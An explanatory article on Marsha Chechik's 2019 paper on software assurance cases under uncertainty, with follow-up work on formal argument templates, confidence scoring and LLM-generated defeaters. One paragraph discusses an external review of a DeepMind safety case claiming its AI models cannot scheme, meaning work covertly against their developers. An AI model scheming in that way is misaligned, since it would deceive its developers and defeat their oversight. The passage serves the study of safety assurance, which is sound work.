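# Marsha Chechik's "Software Assurance in an Uncertain World": assurance cases, uncertainty and machine-learned components

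## What the paper argues and the four kinds of uncertainty it names

*Software Assurance in an Uncertain World* is a 2019 position paper about how engineers can argue that software is safe when they do not fully know what it should do, what conditions it will run in or how it will behave. Marsha Chechik wrote it with Rick Salay, Torin Viger, Sahar Kokaly and Mona Rahimi to accompany her keynote in Prague on 8 April that year at ETAPS, an annual group of European conferences on the theory and practice of software. Chechik is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto who works in software engineering and formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check programs. The paper offers a thesis, three accompanying positions and worked examples, mostly about cars, but reports no experiment.

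The paper's thesis concerns the assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some critical property. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

### How an assurance case works

Work on a safety-critical system begins with hazard analysis. Engineers list the hazards, which are system conditions that could lead to harm. For each hazard, they estimate how severe the harm would be, how probable the hazard is, and how well someone, such as the driver, could control the situation. They use these estimates to assign an integrity level. A higher level requires developers to treat the hazard more rigorously and justify their treatment more strongly. Developers derive safety requirements from the hazards and refine them down to individual code modules. Tests of those modules then provide evidence that the hazards are under control.

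The assurance case connects that evidence to the claim that the system is safe. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) defines six elements. A goal is a claim, and a strategy is the reasoning that breaks a goal into subgoals. A solution is a reference to evidence. A context node sets the scope of a claim, for instance by listing the hazards it covers. A justification gives the reason for a goal or a step, and an assumption is a statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported.

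Chechik and her co-authors borrow a small example from that standard, a control system with a primary and a secondary protection system. The top goal is that the control system is acceptably safe to operate. Two goals support it: the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard, and they have built the software to the integrity levels its hazards require. A strategy splits the hazard goal into three: hazard H1 has been eliminated, H2 has a probability below one in a million per year, and H3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year. The evidence is either formal verification, a mathematical proof about the system, or fault tree analysis, which works back from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The software goal splits into two: the primary protection system meets integrity level 4, and the secondary one meets level 2. Records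 of the development process support both.

At each step down this tree, a reader asks whether the lower goals, if all true, would be enough to support the higher one. The diagram cannot establish whether they are enough. The standard warns that using GSN does not make an argument true, and its later revision, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), leaves the reader to decide whether the top goal has adequate support.

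The largest doubts in the example concern two ovals at the side, neither of which has evidence beneath it. One is the assumption that all hazards have been identified. If a fourth hazard exists, the system can be unsafe even when all three hazard goals are true. The other is a justification, which states that the division of integrity levels between the two protection systems is correct and complete. Origin Consulting (York) remarks that a reader could fairly ask why levels 4 and 2 are the right ones.

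### The thesis, step by step

The authors' reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Software development is full of uncertainty. Nobody can completely specify what the perception system of a self-driving car should do, or nobody can do it at a reasonable cost.
2. Developers record this uncertainty separately at each step of their work, or they do not record it at all.
3. A single assurance case, which the team keeps up to date as a living document, can hold all of it: the doubts, the measures against them, and the confidence that the evidence deserves.
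4. Therefore the assurance case should unify software development, and its purpose is to capture uncertainty and reduce it to an acceptable level.

Premise 1 has the best support. In the abstract of the keynote, Chechik (2019) explained that software can be proved correct only against a specification. Without one, engineers rely on tests, and no formal argument shows that passing a finite set of tests means all future behaviour will be correct. She added that machine learning "only worsens the problem".

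The paper devotes about a sentence to premise 2 and offers no survey of practice. Premise 3 rests on the worked examples. The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because a shared list of open questions could hold every doubt too. An argument adds a link from each doubt to the claim it threatens. In the control-system tree, for example, anyone can see that a weak fault tree for H2 weakens support for the top goal but doesn't affect the claim about H1. "Software Assurance in an Uncertain World" concedes that assurance cases are expensive to create and that a small change to a system can have a large effect on its case. Whether the links are worth the upkeep is an empirical question, and the paper has no data on it. It concentrates instead on what such a case would need, namely rigorous argument, a sound way to combine evidence, and an extension to machine-learned components, whose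 behaviour comes from training data.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

The paper sorts uncertainty by what it is about: the specification, the environment, the system or the argument.

Specification uncertainty concerns what the system is supposed to do. Specifications can be incomplete, contradictory or ambiguous, often because the people who know what they want and the people who write it down use different concepts and words. The paper's running example is pedestrian detection, because nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian to program from. If a car makes a mistake about a child on a scooter, the team may never have decided whether such a child counts as a pedestrian, which is a gap in the specification. The same mistake can happen when the team did decide but never expected scooters on that kind of road, which is a gap in its knowledge of the environment.

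In the paper, the environment includes other vehicles and systems, human operators and physical conditions. One example is software that assumes an aircraft is on the runway if its wheels are turning, and another is a robotic arm that moves exactly as intended towards an object that is no longer there. The aircraft example is hard to classify, because "wheels turning means on the ground" is a belief about the world that someone has written into the specification. Broken and noisy sensors are also hard to classify, and the paper counts them as part of the environment, although a camera is part of the car. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, avoid the problem by giving observation its own category, between the environment and the technical system.

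"Software Assurance in an Uncertain World" puts two different kinds of doubt under system uncertainty. One is a developer's lack of information when making a design decision, such as which platform to build on. The paper recommends that the assurance case record the reasons for the choice, for instance that the team took a fast platform and accepted its greater need for memory. The other kind is doubt about whether the implementation is correct, including whether a verification tool is trustworthy, whether the team met the tool's assumptions, and whether it was the right tool for the requirement. This second kind could as easily go under uncertainty about the argument, because a faulty tool doesn't change the car's software and only weakens the grounds for trusting it.

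Argument uncertainty is uncertainty about how far to trust the safety argument and how much evidence is enough. Researchers have tried to quantify it, for example by treating goals as nodes in a network and computing the probability of each from the probabilities at the leaves. Chechik and her co-authors object that these methods propagate confidence upward without examining where the argument itself is doubtful. Burton and Herd add that the probabilities at the leaves are subjective judgements.

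One doubt can belong to several of the four kinds. The missing fourth hazard in the control system, for example, is a gap in the specification, a surprise from the environment and a hole in the argument. This overlap matters much less if the team uses the list as prompts for finding doubts than it would in a classification meant to put each doubt in exactly one category, and the paper presents the list only as a brief survey. The main distinction is one of level, between argument uncertainty and the other three kinds. Burton and Herd make this distinction explicitly, defining "assurance uncertainty" as incomplete knowledge of how much uncertainty remains in the technical system.

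### Uncertainty and risk

"Software Assurance in an Uncertain World" describes reducing uncertainty to an acceptable level. Safety standards more often refer to reducing risk, and reducing uncertainty does not always reduce risk.

Burton and Herd start from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated decisions under risk, where the probabilities of the outcomes are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. Safety assurance, on their account, tries to turn the latter into the former. They call a machine-learned system acceptably safe if

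P(G | A) ≥ AC

where A stands for the assumptions about the conditions of use, G for the guarantees that the output must meet, and AC for the acceptance criterion. The probability has to weight each situation by how often it occurs in real operation. Engineers cannot observe that probability directly. They measure a failure rate on test samples, which is the number of failures divided by the number of samples, with every sample counting equally. The distance between the measured rate and the real one is uncertainty. The real rate, together with the harm that each failure does, is the risk.

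A team can reduce its uncertainty without reducing the risk. Suppose it tests a pedestrian detector on 1,000 scenes, of which ten show rain at night, and the detector fails on five of those ten and nowhere else. The measured failure rate is 0.5 per cent. The team then learns that a tenth of real driving will take place at night in rain. If the detector still fails in half of such scenes, the real rate is 5 per cent. The team is now less uncertain and its estimate of the risk is ten times higher, but the car is as dangerous as it was before. To reduce the risk, the team would have to improve the detector or keep the car off the road on wet nights.

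An assurance case could therefore leave very little uncertainty and still support the conclusion that nobody should use the system. On a fair reading, this is no objection to the paper, since its top goals are claims of acceptable safety and the uncertainty it discusses is about whether those claims are true. But a reduction in uncertainty is not by itself a measure of progress in safety.

### What a case can record about unknown unknowns

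Premise 3 requires that a team can write down its uncertainty. This is easy for a known unknown, such as the exact stopping distance on ice, but harder for unknown unknowns. The paper is not quite consistent about the latter. It describes them as unknown and unidentifiable events, but soon afterwards recommends hazard analysis to help identify them. The two statements are compatible only if "unidentifiable" means that the team has not been able to find these events with the methods it has used so far.

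Burton and Herd are more pessimistic. They say this kind of total ignorance can't be managed from the system's own perspective, and that only someone with other knowledge of the system and its surroundings can resolve it. Useful work is still possible, though. In *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) propose an approach to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. They claim that it can plausibly increase the assurance that hazard analysis provides under such uncertainty.

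In the control-system example, the engineers cannot add a node for a fourth hazard that no one has thought of, but they can replace the bare assumption that the list is complete with an account of who searched for hazards, how they searched, and which areas they left out. They can also leave room for later discoveries. The 2021 version of GSN has an extension for drawing challenges to an argument into the diagram, so engineers can record doubts raised by an outsider or an accident. The premise holds in a weaker form, because a case can show where an unknown would enter the argument and how hard people looked for it, but not how much they missed. That makes it difficult to establish that the remaining uncertainty is acceptably small.

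### Who decides what is acceptable

The paper says a standard, a company's own processes, or an assessor's judgement could define an acceptable level of uncertainty. It does not rank them, and they may set different levels.

Other work makes the choice more concrete but does not remove it. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), "acceptably safe" means that the system meets its safety requirements well enough for the responsible duty holders to sign it off under British defence policy. It allows that other fields may use other criteria, such as a regulator's approval. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the remaining risk is judged acceptable, but, as *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out, neither the Act nor the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST defines "acceptable". That work also distinguishes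 what a society accepts from what is ethically acceptable.

The pedestrian is an obvious omission from the paper's list. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that judgements of acceptable risk depend on values and need civic legitimacy, including guidance or involvement from regulators and a real say for the people affected. An engineer can follow every recommendation in Chechik's paper and still have no authority to decide how many missed pedestrians are tolerable.

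An argument can state its doubts and still not justify accepting them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that its AI models cannot scheme, that is, work covertly against their developers. The company had made its doubts explicit, as premise 3 requires, by listing reasons why the argument might fail, but maintained that it would hold for the near future anyway. The reviewers objected that the company had neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

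### How Chechik restated the position

Chechik returned to the subject twice more in 2019. In a companion paper for VSTTE, a conference on verified software, the same five authors built on the thesis by proposing a framework for identifying, assessing and addressing uncertainty in an assurance case. They called it a vision and listed the problems that had to be solved to achieve it. In *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning*, Chechik (2019) presented the same framework to requirements engineers and applied it to both conventional and machine-learned systems. She also described new work on writing requirements for machine-learned components, which are appealing because they can learn concepts nobody can specify, though this also makes their safety hard to assess.

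Chechik's emphasis had changed by November 2022, when she gave a keynote at the ESEC/FSE software engineering conference in Singapore. The abstract does not contain the word "uncertainty". Chechik (2022) focused on practical problems: safety arguments are long and costly to maintain, their writers easily miss cases, and subsystems that are each safe can be unsafe together. She also explained that machine-learned components are difficult to assure because a requirement such as detecting every pedestrian at a crossing applies to the whole vehicle and is too high-level for analysing any one component. She no longer presented the assurance case as a "grand unifier", but made the more modest claim that safety assurance should be "an integral part" of building software and needs better tools to become one.

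## When a safety argument counts as rigorous

An assurance case can record a team's doubts only if its steps are clear enough to show where each doubt applies. Chechik and her co-authors therefore take as their first position that arguments should be as rigorous as possible. They accept that even an informal argument improves safety, because writing one makes people break the top goal into parts and examine them critically. But engineers tend to choose the parts by experience and preference, and seldom check whether the list is complete. Developers and regulators can then wrongly believe that they have reasoned rigorously.

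### Three meanings of "formal"

Computer scientists often equate rigour with formality, which can mean several things. *Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) distinguishes three of them: syntax, symbols and deduction.

Formal syntax is a set of rules for how the pieces of an argument fit together. GSN has rules about which kinds of box may support which others, but the text inside each box is ordinary language. A symbolic language replaces that text with formulas, so "the thrust reversers stay off unless the aircraft is on the ground" becomes something like ¬on_ground → ¬reversers_on. In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. In an inductive argument, true premises make the conclusion likely, but new evidence can still overturn it. An argument can be deductive without symbols, as in "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal."

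The computer scientist John Rushby has argued for using all three. His *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010) translates a prose version of the control-system argument into formulas for a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks proofs. Under the central formula, the system is safe if the safety claim is appropriate for it and it handles every hazard. The prover checks the argument in seconds and lists every premise it has used, but it does not find the hazards. A separate premise is that H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards if the hazard analysis document is good, and human reviewers decide whether it is.

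Chechik and her co-authors describe Rushby as a proponent of completely deductive reasoning and place themselves a little closer to ordinary practice. They borrow Bandur and McDermid's phrase "formal modulo engineering expertise", which means that the structure of the argument should be formal but engineers still judge which facts are obvious and which evidence is relevant. The two positions are close, since Rushby also leaves hazard identification to people and does not propose removing the parts of a case that are hard to formalise.

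The paper allows a rigorous argument to include steps that are not deductive. A step is deductive if its written justification supplies a rule of inference. Otherwise, the paper calls the step weaker but still rigorous, and suggests using the justification to say how much weaker. On this view, an argument is rigorous when each step has a stated reason and each assumption appears as a claim that someone can challenge.

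### The lane management example

The paper illustrates this with two partial arguments for the safety of a car's lane management system, which helps keep the car in its lane.

One argument divides the top goal, that the system is safe, into a goal for each subsystem, and then divides those goals by hazard. This assumes that a system is safe whenever each of its subsystems is safe, but the assumption is missing from the diagram and can easily be false. For example, a camera may report the lane correctly but a fifth of a second late, as its specification allows, to a steering controller that works correctly on prompt data. Each part meets its own standard, yet together they can steer the car out of its lane. The argument also lacks a claim that its list of subsystems is complete, and it does not identify the hazards, so an assessor cannot tell whether the lower goals are relevant.

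Further down, the argument does contain goals stating that it covers all the hazards. Their only support is that nobody has found any others, with no account of how anyone looked. The authors classify this as an argument from ignorance. In an example from Graydon, a householder who looks inside the garage and sees no car has good grounds for saying that no car is there, and the strength of those grounds depends on how good the search was. "We found no other hazards" can also be a sound argument, but only if the team describes its search.

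The other argument starts from hazards. It defines two, H1 and H2, and supports the top goal G1 with three subgoals. G2 says that the team has adequately mitigated H1, and G4 says the same of H2. G3C is a completeness claim, which says that no other hazard is prevalent enough to make G1 false. A justification presents the step as a proof by exhaustive cases:

G3C → ((G2 ∧ G4) → G1)

If H1 and H2 are the only hazards that could make the system unsafe, mitigating both is enough to make it safe. This is logically the same as saying that G1 is true whenever G3C, G2 and G4 are all true.

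The hazard-first argument then splits G2 and G4 by subsystem, again with completeness claims. Those claims are easier to support in this order because the team no longer has to show that safe subsystems always make a safe system. For H1, it only has to show that it has listed every relevant subsystem.

### What a deductive step guarantees

Suppose an assessor looks at the evidence and gives each of the three subgoals a probability of 0.95. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, so all three are true with a probability of at least 0.85. Since G1 follows from them, its probability is also at least 0.85. The calculation does not assume that the subgoals are independent, which is useful because one careless hazard analysis could undermine all three. The subsystem-first argument allows no such calculation, because even if the assessor were certain that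 every subsystem was safe, the argument would not limit the chance that the system as a whole is unsafe.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of subgoals grows. With twenty subgoals at 0.95 each, the same sum gives a lower bound of zero.

Now suppose the team has overlooked a third hazard, in which the system follows old lane markings through roadworks and into a barrier. G2 and G4 may still be true, and the inference is still valid, because G1 would follow if the list were complete. But G3C is false, so the argument no longer gives any reason to believe G1. The deduction provided no check on the 0.95 for G3C, which was someone's estimate.

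Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a framework that also calls for deductive steps. For a step that works through a list to be deductive, the list must be complete and the claim must distribute over it, meaning that if the claim holds for each item, it also holds for the whole. Suppose "acceptably safe" means less than one dangerous event per million hours of driving, and the team calls a hazard mitigated when it alone stays below that limit. Two hazards that each cause 0.8 events per million hours would both pass, but together they would cause 1.6, and the system would fail. The lane management step is deductive only if the definition of "adequately mitigated" rules this out, for instance by allotting each hazard half of the total. The paper's justification doesn't state this condition, so even its model example contains a hidden assumption.

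Assurance 2.0 is stricter than Chechik's paper about inductive steps. Bloomfield and Rushby accept them early in development but want the finished argument to use them only where strictly necessary. Until then, they suggest adding a placeholder claim to indicate that something is missing. This makes the step nominally deductive, and the gap stays visible because the claim is unsupported. They name Chechik's group as like-minded. The two groups developed their proposals separately, but the 2019 paper had already drawn on Rushby's earlier work, which makes their agreement less striking. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat logical soundness as only one of four perspectives on how far to trust a case.

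### Graydon's objections

Graydon had described almost exactly the move from an informal argument to G3C. According to Graydon, most safety arguments start from the premise that engineers searched adequately for hazards and manage every hazard they found, and conclude that they manage all hazards. An accident caused by an unidentified hazard would refute that conclusion. Engineers can make the argument deductive by changing the premise to claim that they identified all hazards, but this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". In the lane management case, the inductive step was originally from the subgoals to G1 and is now from the evidence to G3C.

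Graydon also doubted that formality would catch the mistakes people actually make. Greenwell and colleagues had reviewed three safety arguments and found 45 fallacies, including 16 cases of using the wrong reasons and ten of fallacious language. Chechik and her co-authors cite this review to show that arguments need more rigour. But none of the seven kinds of fallacy found was strictly a flaw of logical form, the only kind a proof checker can detect on its own. Graydon illustrates the problem with a short program that "proves" the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river, given that it is a bank and that banks are adjacent to rivers.

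Symbols also make safety cases harder to follow for the many managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who need to read them but have never studied formal logic. Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed formalising safety arguments and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them, or even of a problem that formalising could solve.

The 2019 paper does not discuss this critique, but it contains a reply to the point about induction. It accepts that G2, G3C and G4 remain uncertain, but argues that the uncertainty is now visible and attached to particular claims, so people can examine it and look for evidence. In the subsystem-first argument, the uncertainty was hidden in the step itself, where nobody had to defend it. This is an advantage, but a team can easily waste it. The paper leaves G3C undeveloped, to be supported directly by evidence, and a team that wrote "no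 other hazards found" there would repeat the argument from ignorance.

The objection about readership is weaker for the lane management example, because its boxes still contain English sentences, but the objection about evidence still applies. Graydon proposed experiments that could settle it, such as timing reviewers with and without automatic checks, testing how well readers from different professions understand a formal argument, and measuring how much assessors agree. "Software Assurance in an Uncertain World" reports no such experiments.

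### Templates and machine-checked arguments

Chechik's group went on to build tools. In 2020 it published a set of templates for deductive steps under the title "Just Enough Formality in Assurance Argument Structures", and tried them both on writing new cases and on improving existing ones. Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, explain how they work. A claim says that every member of a set X has a property P. A domain decomposition splits the set into smaller sets X₁ to Xₙ and claims P for each. It is deductive if the smaller sets cover the original:

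X ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

This is a completeness claim stated mathematically. A property decomposition instead splits P into smaller properties, and requires a justification that together they imply P.

The group proved these results in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. Engineers who do not know Lean can choose from about 30 patterns for statements about the order of events, and the tool looks for a stored proof that fits. For a vending machine, it could use the fact that if payment always comes before serving, and serving always comes before a restart, then payment always comes before a restart. Sometimes the tool finds only part of a proof. Murphy and colleagues say that fully formalising and automating assurance cases is neither realistic nor desirable.

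By 2023 this work had grown into ForeMoSt, a framework for checking argument steps about models of a system. When the group evaluated it on case studies from the literature, it could validate and extend published assurance cases, support arguments about large models and handle several types of model.

In *PLACIDUS*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024) moved from checking single steps to whole assurance cases, and from single products to product lines, which are families of products with different optional features. Writing a separate argument for every product is often impractical, so PLACIDUS produces one argument with labels showing which parts apply to which products. Engineers can derive a case for each product from it.

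The case study is a medical infusion pump with six optional features, which give 64 possible combinations. Only 36 are allowed, because a pump for several drugs must check the drug type and a pump with a programmable rate must check the rate. The top goal is that after an alarm the pump gives no dose until someone clears the alarm. A search of the model finds every alarm state, and each state becomes a separate goal in the argument. A Lean proof establishes that this kind of split omits none of the listed states. A model checker, which searches a model's possible behaviours for violations, found none for the excessive dose rate alarm in any pump that checks the rate.

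Lean can prove that the list is complete here because the list comes from a finite model, but it cannot prove that a list of real-world hazards is complete. People must still judge whether the model matches the pump and whether the formula expresses the requirement. The argument lists these as goals, but the case study does not yet supply all the evidence for them. The editing tool is not connected to Lean, so experts verify the templates by hand in advance. Murphy and colleagues built this narrow, partial case themselves to demonstrate the method, and they say it needs further testing, ideally with engineers in industry. The case is good evidence that a computer can check an argument's structure, but it does not show whether such checks find errors that reviewers would miss, which was Graydon's question.

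### Restructuring a case after a change

Even a rigorous argument describes a system that will change, and *Software Assurance in an Uncertain World* (2019) raises the concern that a small change can disrupt much of an expensive assurance case. Björnander, Land and colleagues share this concern in *A Method to Formally Evaluate Safety Case Arguments against a System Architecture*. The 2019 paper suggests limiting the disruption by ordering the decomposition so that the goals most likely to change are low in the tree.

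Suppose the team replaces the camera in the lane management system. In the hazard-first argument, the camera appears near the bottom, under each hazard that it affects. The team reworks the camera's goals and checks that its lists of subsystems are still complete. If the same goals are true of the new camera, G1 still follows, and the team can keep the deductive steps above them. In the subsystem-first argument, the camera's goal is directly below the top one, so the team has to reconsider the assumption that safe subsystems make a safe system, which could well be false with the new camera.

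Discovering a new hazard has the opposite effect. It falsifies G3C, which is just below the top of the hazard-first argument, but in the subsystem-first argument it adds goals further down. No single order suits every change, so a team has to guess which kind of change is more likely.

"Software Assurance in an Uncertain World" says that reordering an argument can improve an assurance case without affecting its meaning. The paper's example suggests this is too simple, because the two orders need different completeness claims, and one set is easier to defend than the other. A team that reorders its argument has to justify the new claims.

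Tools can help find the parts of a case that a change affects. Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021) formally verified an analysis of this kind for product-line safety cases. In 2024, Murphy and colleagues still listed repairing proofs after a product line changes as future work. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) has since proposed a formal approach to building cases for product lines that change over time.

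## Combining evidence and finding the doubts that remain

The deductive steps in the lane management argument shift the doubt to the evidence, which usually comes from several techniques that miss different problems. Chechik and her co-authors' second position is that engineers need to know exactly when each technique works and how to combine its results with those of others. Safety standards such as ISO 26262, for cars, recommend tests and verification methods but leave it unclear how to combine partial results.

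The paper names two relations between techniques. One technique complements another if it can check kinds of requirement that the other cannot. For example, test cases can complement bounded model checking, which automatically searches program runs up to a fixed length for violations of a property. One technique supports another if it can detect faults in the other's results, as when engineers use a model checker to find out which of another tool's warnings are real. Some requirement goes unchecked if a complementary technique is missing, while an error in a supporting technique can lead engineers to reject a correct result.

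### Confidence scores

Other methods calculate confidence in the top goal from scores at the leaves. Chechik and her co-authors object that these methods also treat evidence as a black box. For example, the formula includes a score of 0.8 for a test report, but not which faults the tests could have found or whether another technique covers the other faults.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report that became a journal article in 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques. They altered the proposals' worked examples to look for implausible results, and found counterexamples for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce and one had an example unsuited to the test. In six techniques, good evidence for one claim could mask missing or contrary evidence.

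In one counterexample, the top claim is that the developers have dealt with all 21 of a system's hazards. With good evidence about every hazard, the technique gives this claim a score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then cut the score of the evidence about hazard H20 from 0.8 to 0.05. The top claim should lose nearly all its support, but its score only fell to 0.765 and the technique still accepted the argument. When they relabelled hazards H1 to H19 as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score fell to 0.079.

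In a counterexample to another technique, confidence that the hazard list is complete drops from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, but the calculated confidence in safety drops only from about 90 to 86 per cent.

Counterexamples show that a technique can fail, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway accept this and do not attribute the failures to the underlying probability theory. They place the burden of proof on those who propose the techniques, and conclude that nobody should use these scores to decide whether to deploy a critical system unless there is strong evidence that the scores are trustworthy.

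The probability bound for the lane management system avoids the masking problem, because the chance that all the subgoals are true cannot exceed the chance that the least likely one is true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use such bounds in a method and show that it withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They recommend the method as an additional tool and still judge a case mainly by its logic and by critical debate.

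### The code-review example

The 2019 paper illustrates support with a procedure from Carlan, Beyene and Ruess. Static analysis tools first examine the code without running it, and colleagues may also review it by hand. This produces a list of suspected errors, some of which are false alarms.

For each suspected error, the engineers add a statement to the program that the error never occurs, then run a bounded model checker on the program. If the checker verifies the statement, they delete the warning. If it finds a violation, the error is real, and they get an error trace, the sequence of steps leading to the error. A further calculation finds the conditions outside the program's control, such as particular sensor values, under which the error happens. The engineers add the trace and conditions to the error's description to help whoever has to fix it.

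We can trust the combination of model checking and static analysis because they work on completely different principles, so they are less likely to make the same mistake.

The procedure removes false alarms (false positives). It can't find errors that the static analysis and the reviewers missed, because the model checker only tests what is already on the list. Finding those errors would take an additional technique, such as further testing. The paper's wording is confusing here because it introduces the static analysis tools as producing false negatives (missed errors), then describes a remedy for false positives.

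### How a second check can weaken the evidence

Suppose a program stores sensor readings in a buffer with room for twelve. The sensor can send up to twenty readings, and a loop writes one per pass. On the thirteenth pass, the program writes past the end of the buffer and may corrupt other data. Static analysis correctly flags a possible overrun. The engineers then run the model checker with a limit of ten passes. It finds no overrun because none occurs in the first ten passes, so the engineers delete the warning.

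The team now has worse evidence than if it had never used the model checker, but the evidence looks better because the report is shorter and a second, independent tool has apparently cleared the code.

Some bounded model checkers can test whether the limit is high enough by checking whether the loop could continue after the last pass explored. In this example it could, so the engineers learn only that the first ten passes are safe, and the warning should stay. If they raise the limit to twenty, the checker will find the overrun, which happens when the sensor sends more than twelve readings, and produce a trace. If the test had shown that the loop always stops within ten passes, a clean result would have covered every run of the loop that the checker's assumptions allow.

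Chechik and her co-authors leave open how to ensure that the model checker and the static analysis tools make the same assumptions about the environment. If someone has wrongly told the checker that the sensor never sends more than ten readings, the limit of ten passes looks sufficient and the engineers still delete a true warning. The co-authors also leave open how many passes to explore, what to do when the checker runs out of resources without an answer, and when in general to trust a "yes". When there is no answer, the cautious choice is to keep the warning, although on a large program this could leave many of the false alarms in place.

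An assurance case could make these conditions explicit. The claim that every deleted warning was a false alarm would need subgoals stating that the limit covers all possible runs and that the assumed sensor range matches the real one.

### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence may fail. For example, a reviewer might ask, "What if the loop runs more than ten times?" In eliminative argumentation, engineers write such doubts into the assurance case and build confidence by removing them. Any they cannot remove stay in the case as residual doubt. The 2019 paper mentions the idea only briefly, as related work, but Chechik's group has since used it in several studies.

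*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes what happens after someone raises a defeater. Until the team has investigated it, the part of the argument it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does everything above that part, up to the top claim. If the defeater is correct, the team must change the argument and possibly the system, or, if the flaw is small enough, accept it as a residual risk. If the defeater is mistaken, the team records why, which may help later readers with the same doubt.

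In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues applied eliminative argumentation to the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. One claim is that a large graphite block will safely absorb a beam that operators need to dispose of. A defeater for this claim is that a beam with a high energy density could overheat the block. The team answered it with claims about how much heat the block can take and how long it has to cool, supported by a rule that no experiment may start while the block might be too hot.

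Four engineers built this case in about three months, from public documents. CERN experts then reviewed 105 of the defeaters. They confirmed all 102 that the team had considered relevant, ten of which the documents had not covered in detail. They also identified six relevant doubts that the team had missed or dismissed, so the team had found 102 of the 108 relevant doubts, or 94 per cent. That percentage leaves out any doubt that occurred to neither group. The collider was a mature, well-documented system, and Viger and colleagues expect lower percentages for systems still in development.

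### Generating defeaters with a language model

Engineers can overlook defeaters because they are short of time or inclined to believe their own argument. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed using generative AI to suggest more defeaters. Viger, Murphy and colleagues, including Chechik, built and tested such a method in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2024).

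GPT-4 was given fragments of two industrial assurance cases, the CERN case and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. Each defeater had to include the flaw, its place in the argument and why it mattered. One defeater, which included the name of the affected claim, was that the CERN argument relied totally on the beam loss monitors, so a fault in them could leave a dangerous beam undetected.

Developers of the two cases confirmed that 25 per cent of the 171 generated defeaters were reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. The same research collaboration had built the CERN case, so some of the confirmation came from people close to the project. But they were admitting gaps in their own work, which makes it less likely that they confirmed too many. In a later talk on the project, also titled *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) put the share of hopelessly irrelevant or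 incoherent defeaters at about 5 per cent. Most of the unconfirmed defeaters were therefore at least intelligible, so someone had to read and think about them.

Viger also reported a separate study in which eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases. They added about 32 per cent of the generated defeaters to their cases. These were different people judging a different question, whether a suggestion was worth including, so the result does not replicate the 25 per cent. About 23 per cent of the defeaters in the study came only from the practitioners and about 30 per cent only from the model. A team that relied on the model alone would have missed the practitioners' 23 per cent, so the two sources complement each other in roughly the 2019 paper's sense.

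### Whether ratings of defeaters measure quality

In the 2024 study, reviewers also scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater as 0 for absent or unacceptable, 1 for generic, or 2 for specific and reasonable. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed the scores and found that two reviewers often disagreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

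κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer used each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the "why" scores in the cruise control case, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 per cent. Both gave mostly 2s, so they would have agreed on about 57 per cent by chance, and kappa was −0.024.

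| | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.383 | 0.442 | −0.024 |
| CERN | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.147 |

The reviewers agreed moderately at best on where a flaw lay, and hardly at all on whether the reason given for it was good. Their disagreement matters more for Viger's statement that about 52 per cent of the defeaters gave concrete information in all three parts than for the 25 per cent figure. It does not directly undermine the 25 per cent figure, which rests on confirmation by developers.

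Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers to score the "what" and "why" automatically, mainly using defeaters that the reviewers had scored alike. They tested the classifiers on defeaters that the reviewers had scored differently. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and describe the approach as more objective than human review.

The numbers do not support that description. The 0.84 appears to count a score as correct if it matches either reviewer's. Neither reviewer gave any 0s for "what" or "why" in the test set, so wherever they disagreed, one gave a 1 and the other a 2, and either score would have counted as correct. The preferred model gave a 2 in 169 of 184 scores, compared with 102 and 125 for the two reviewers. A rule that gave every defeater a 2 would have done about as well.

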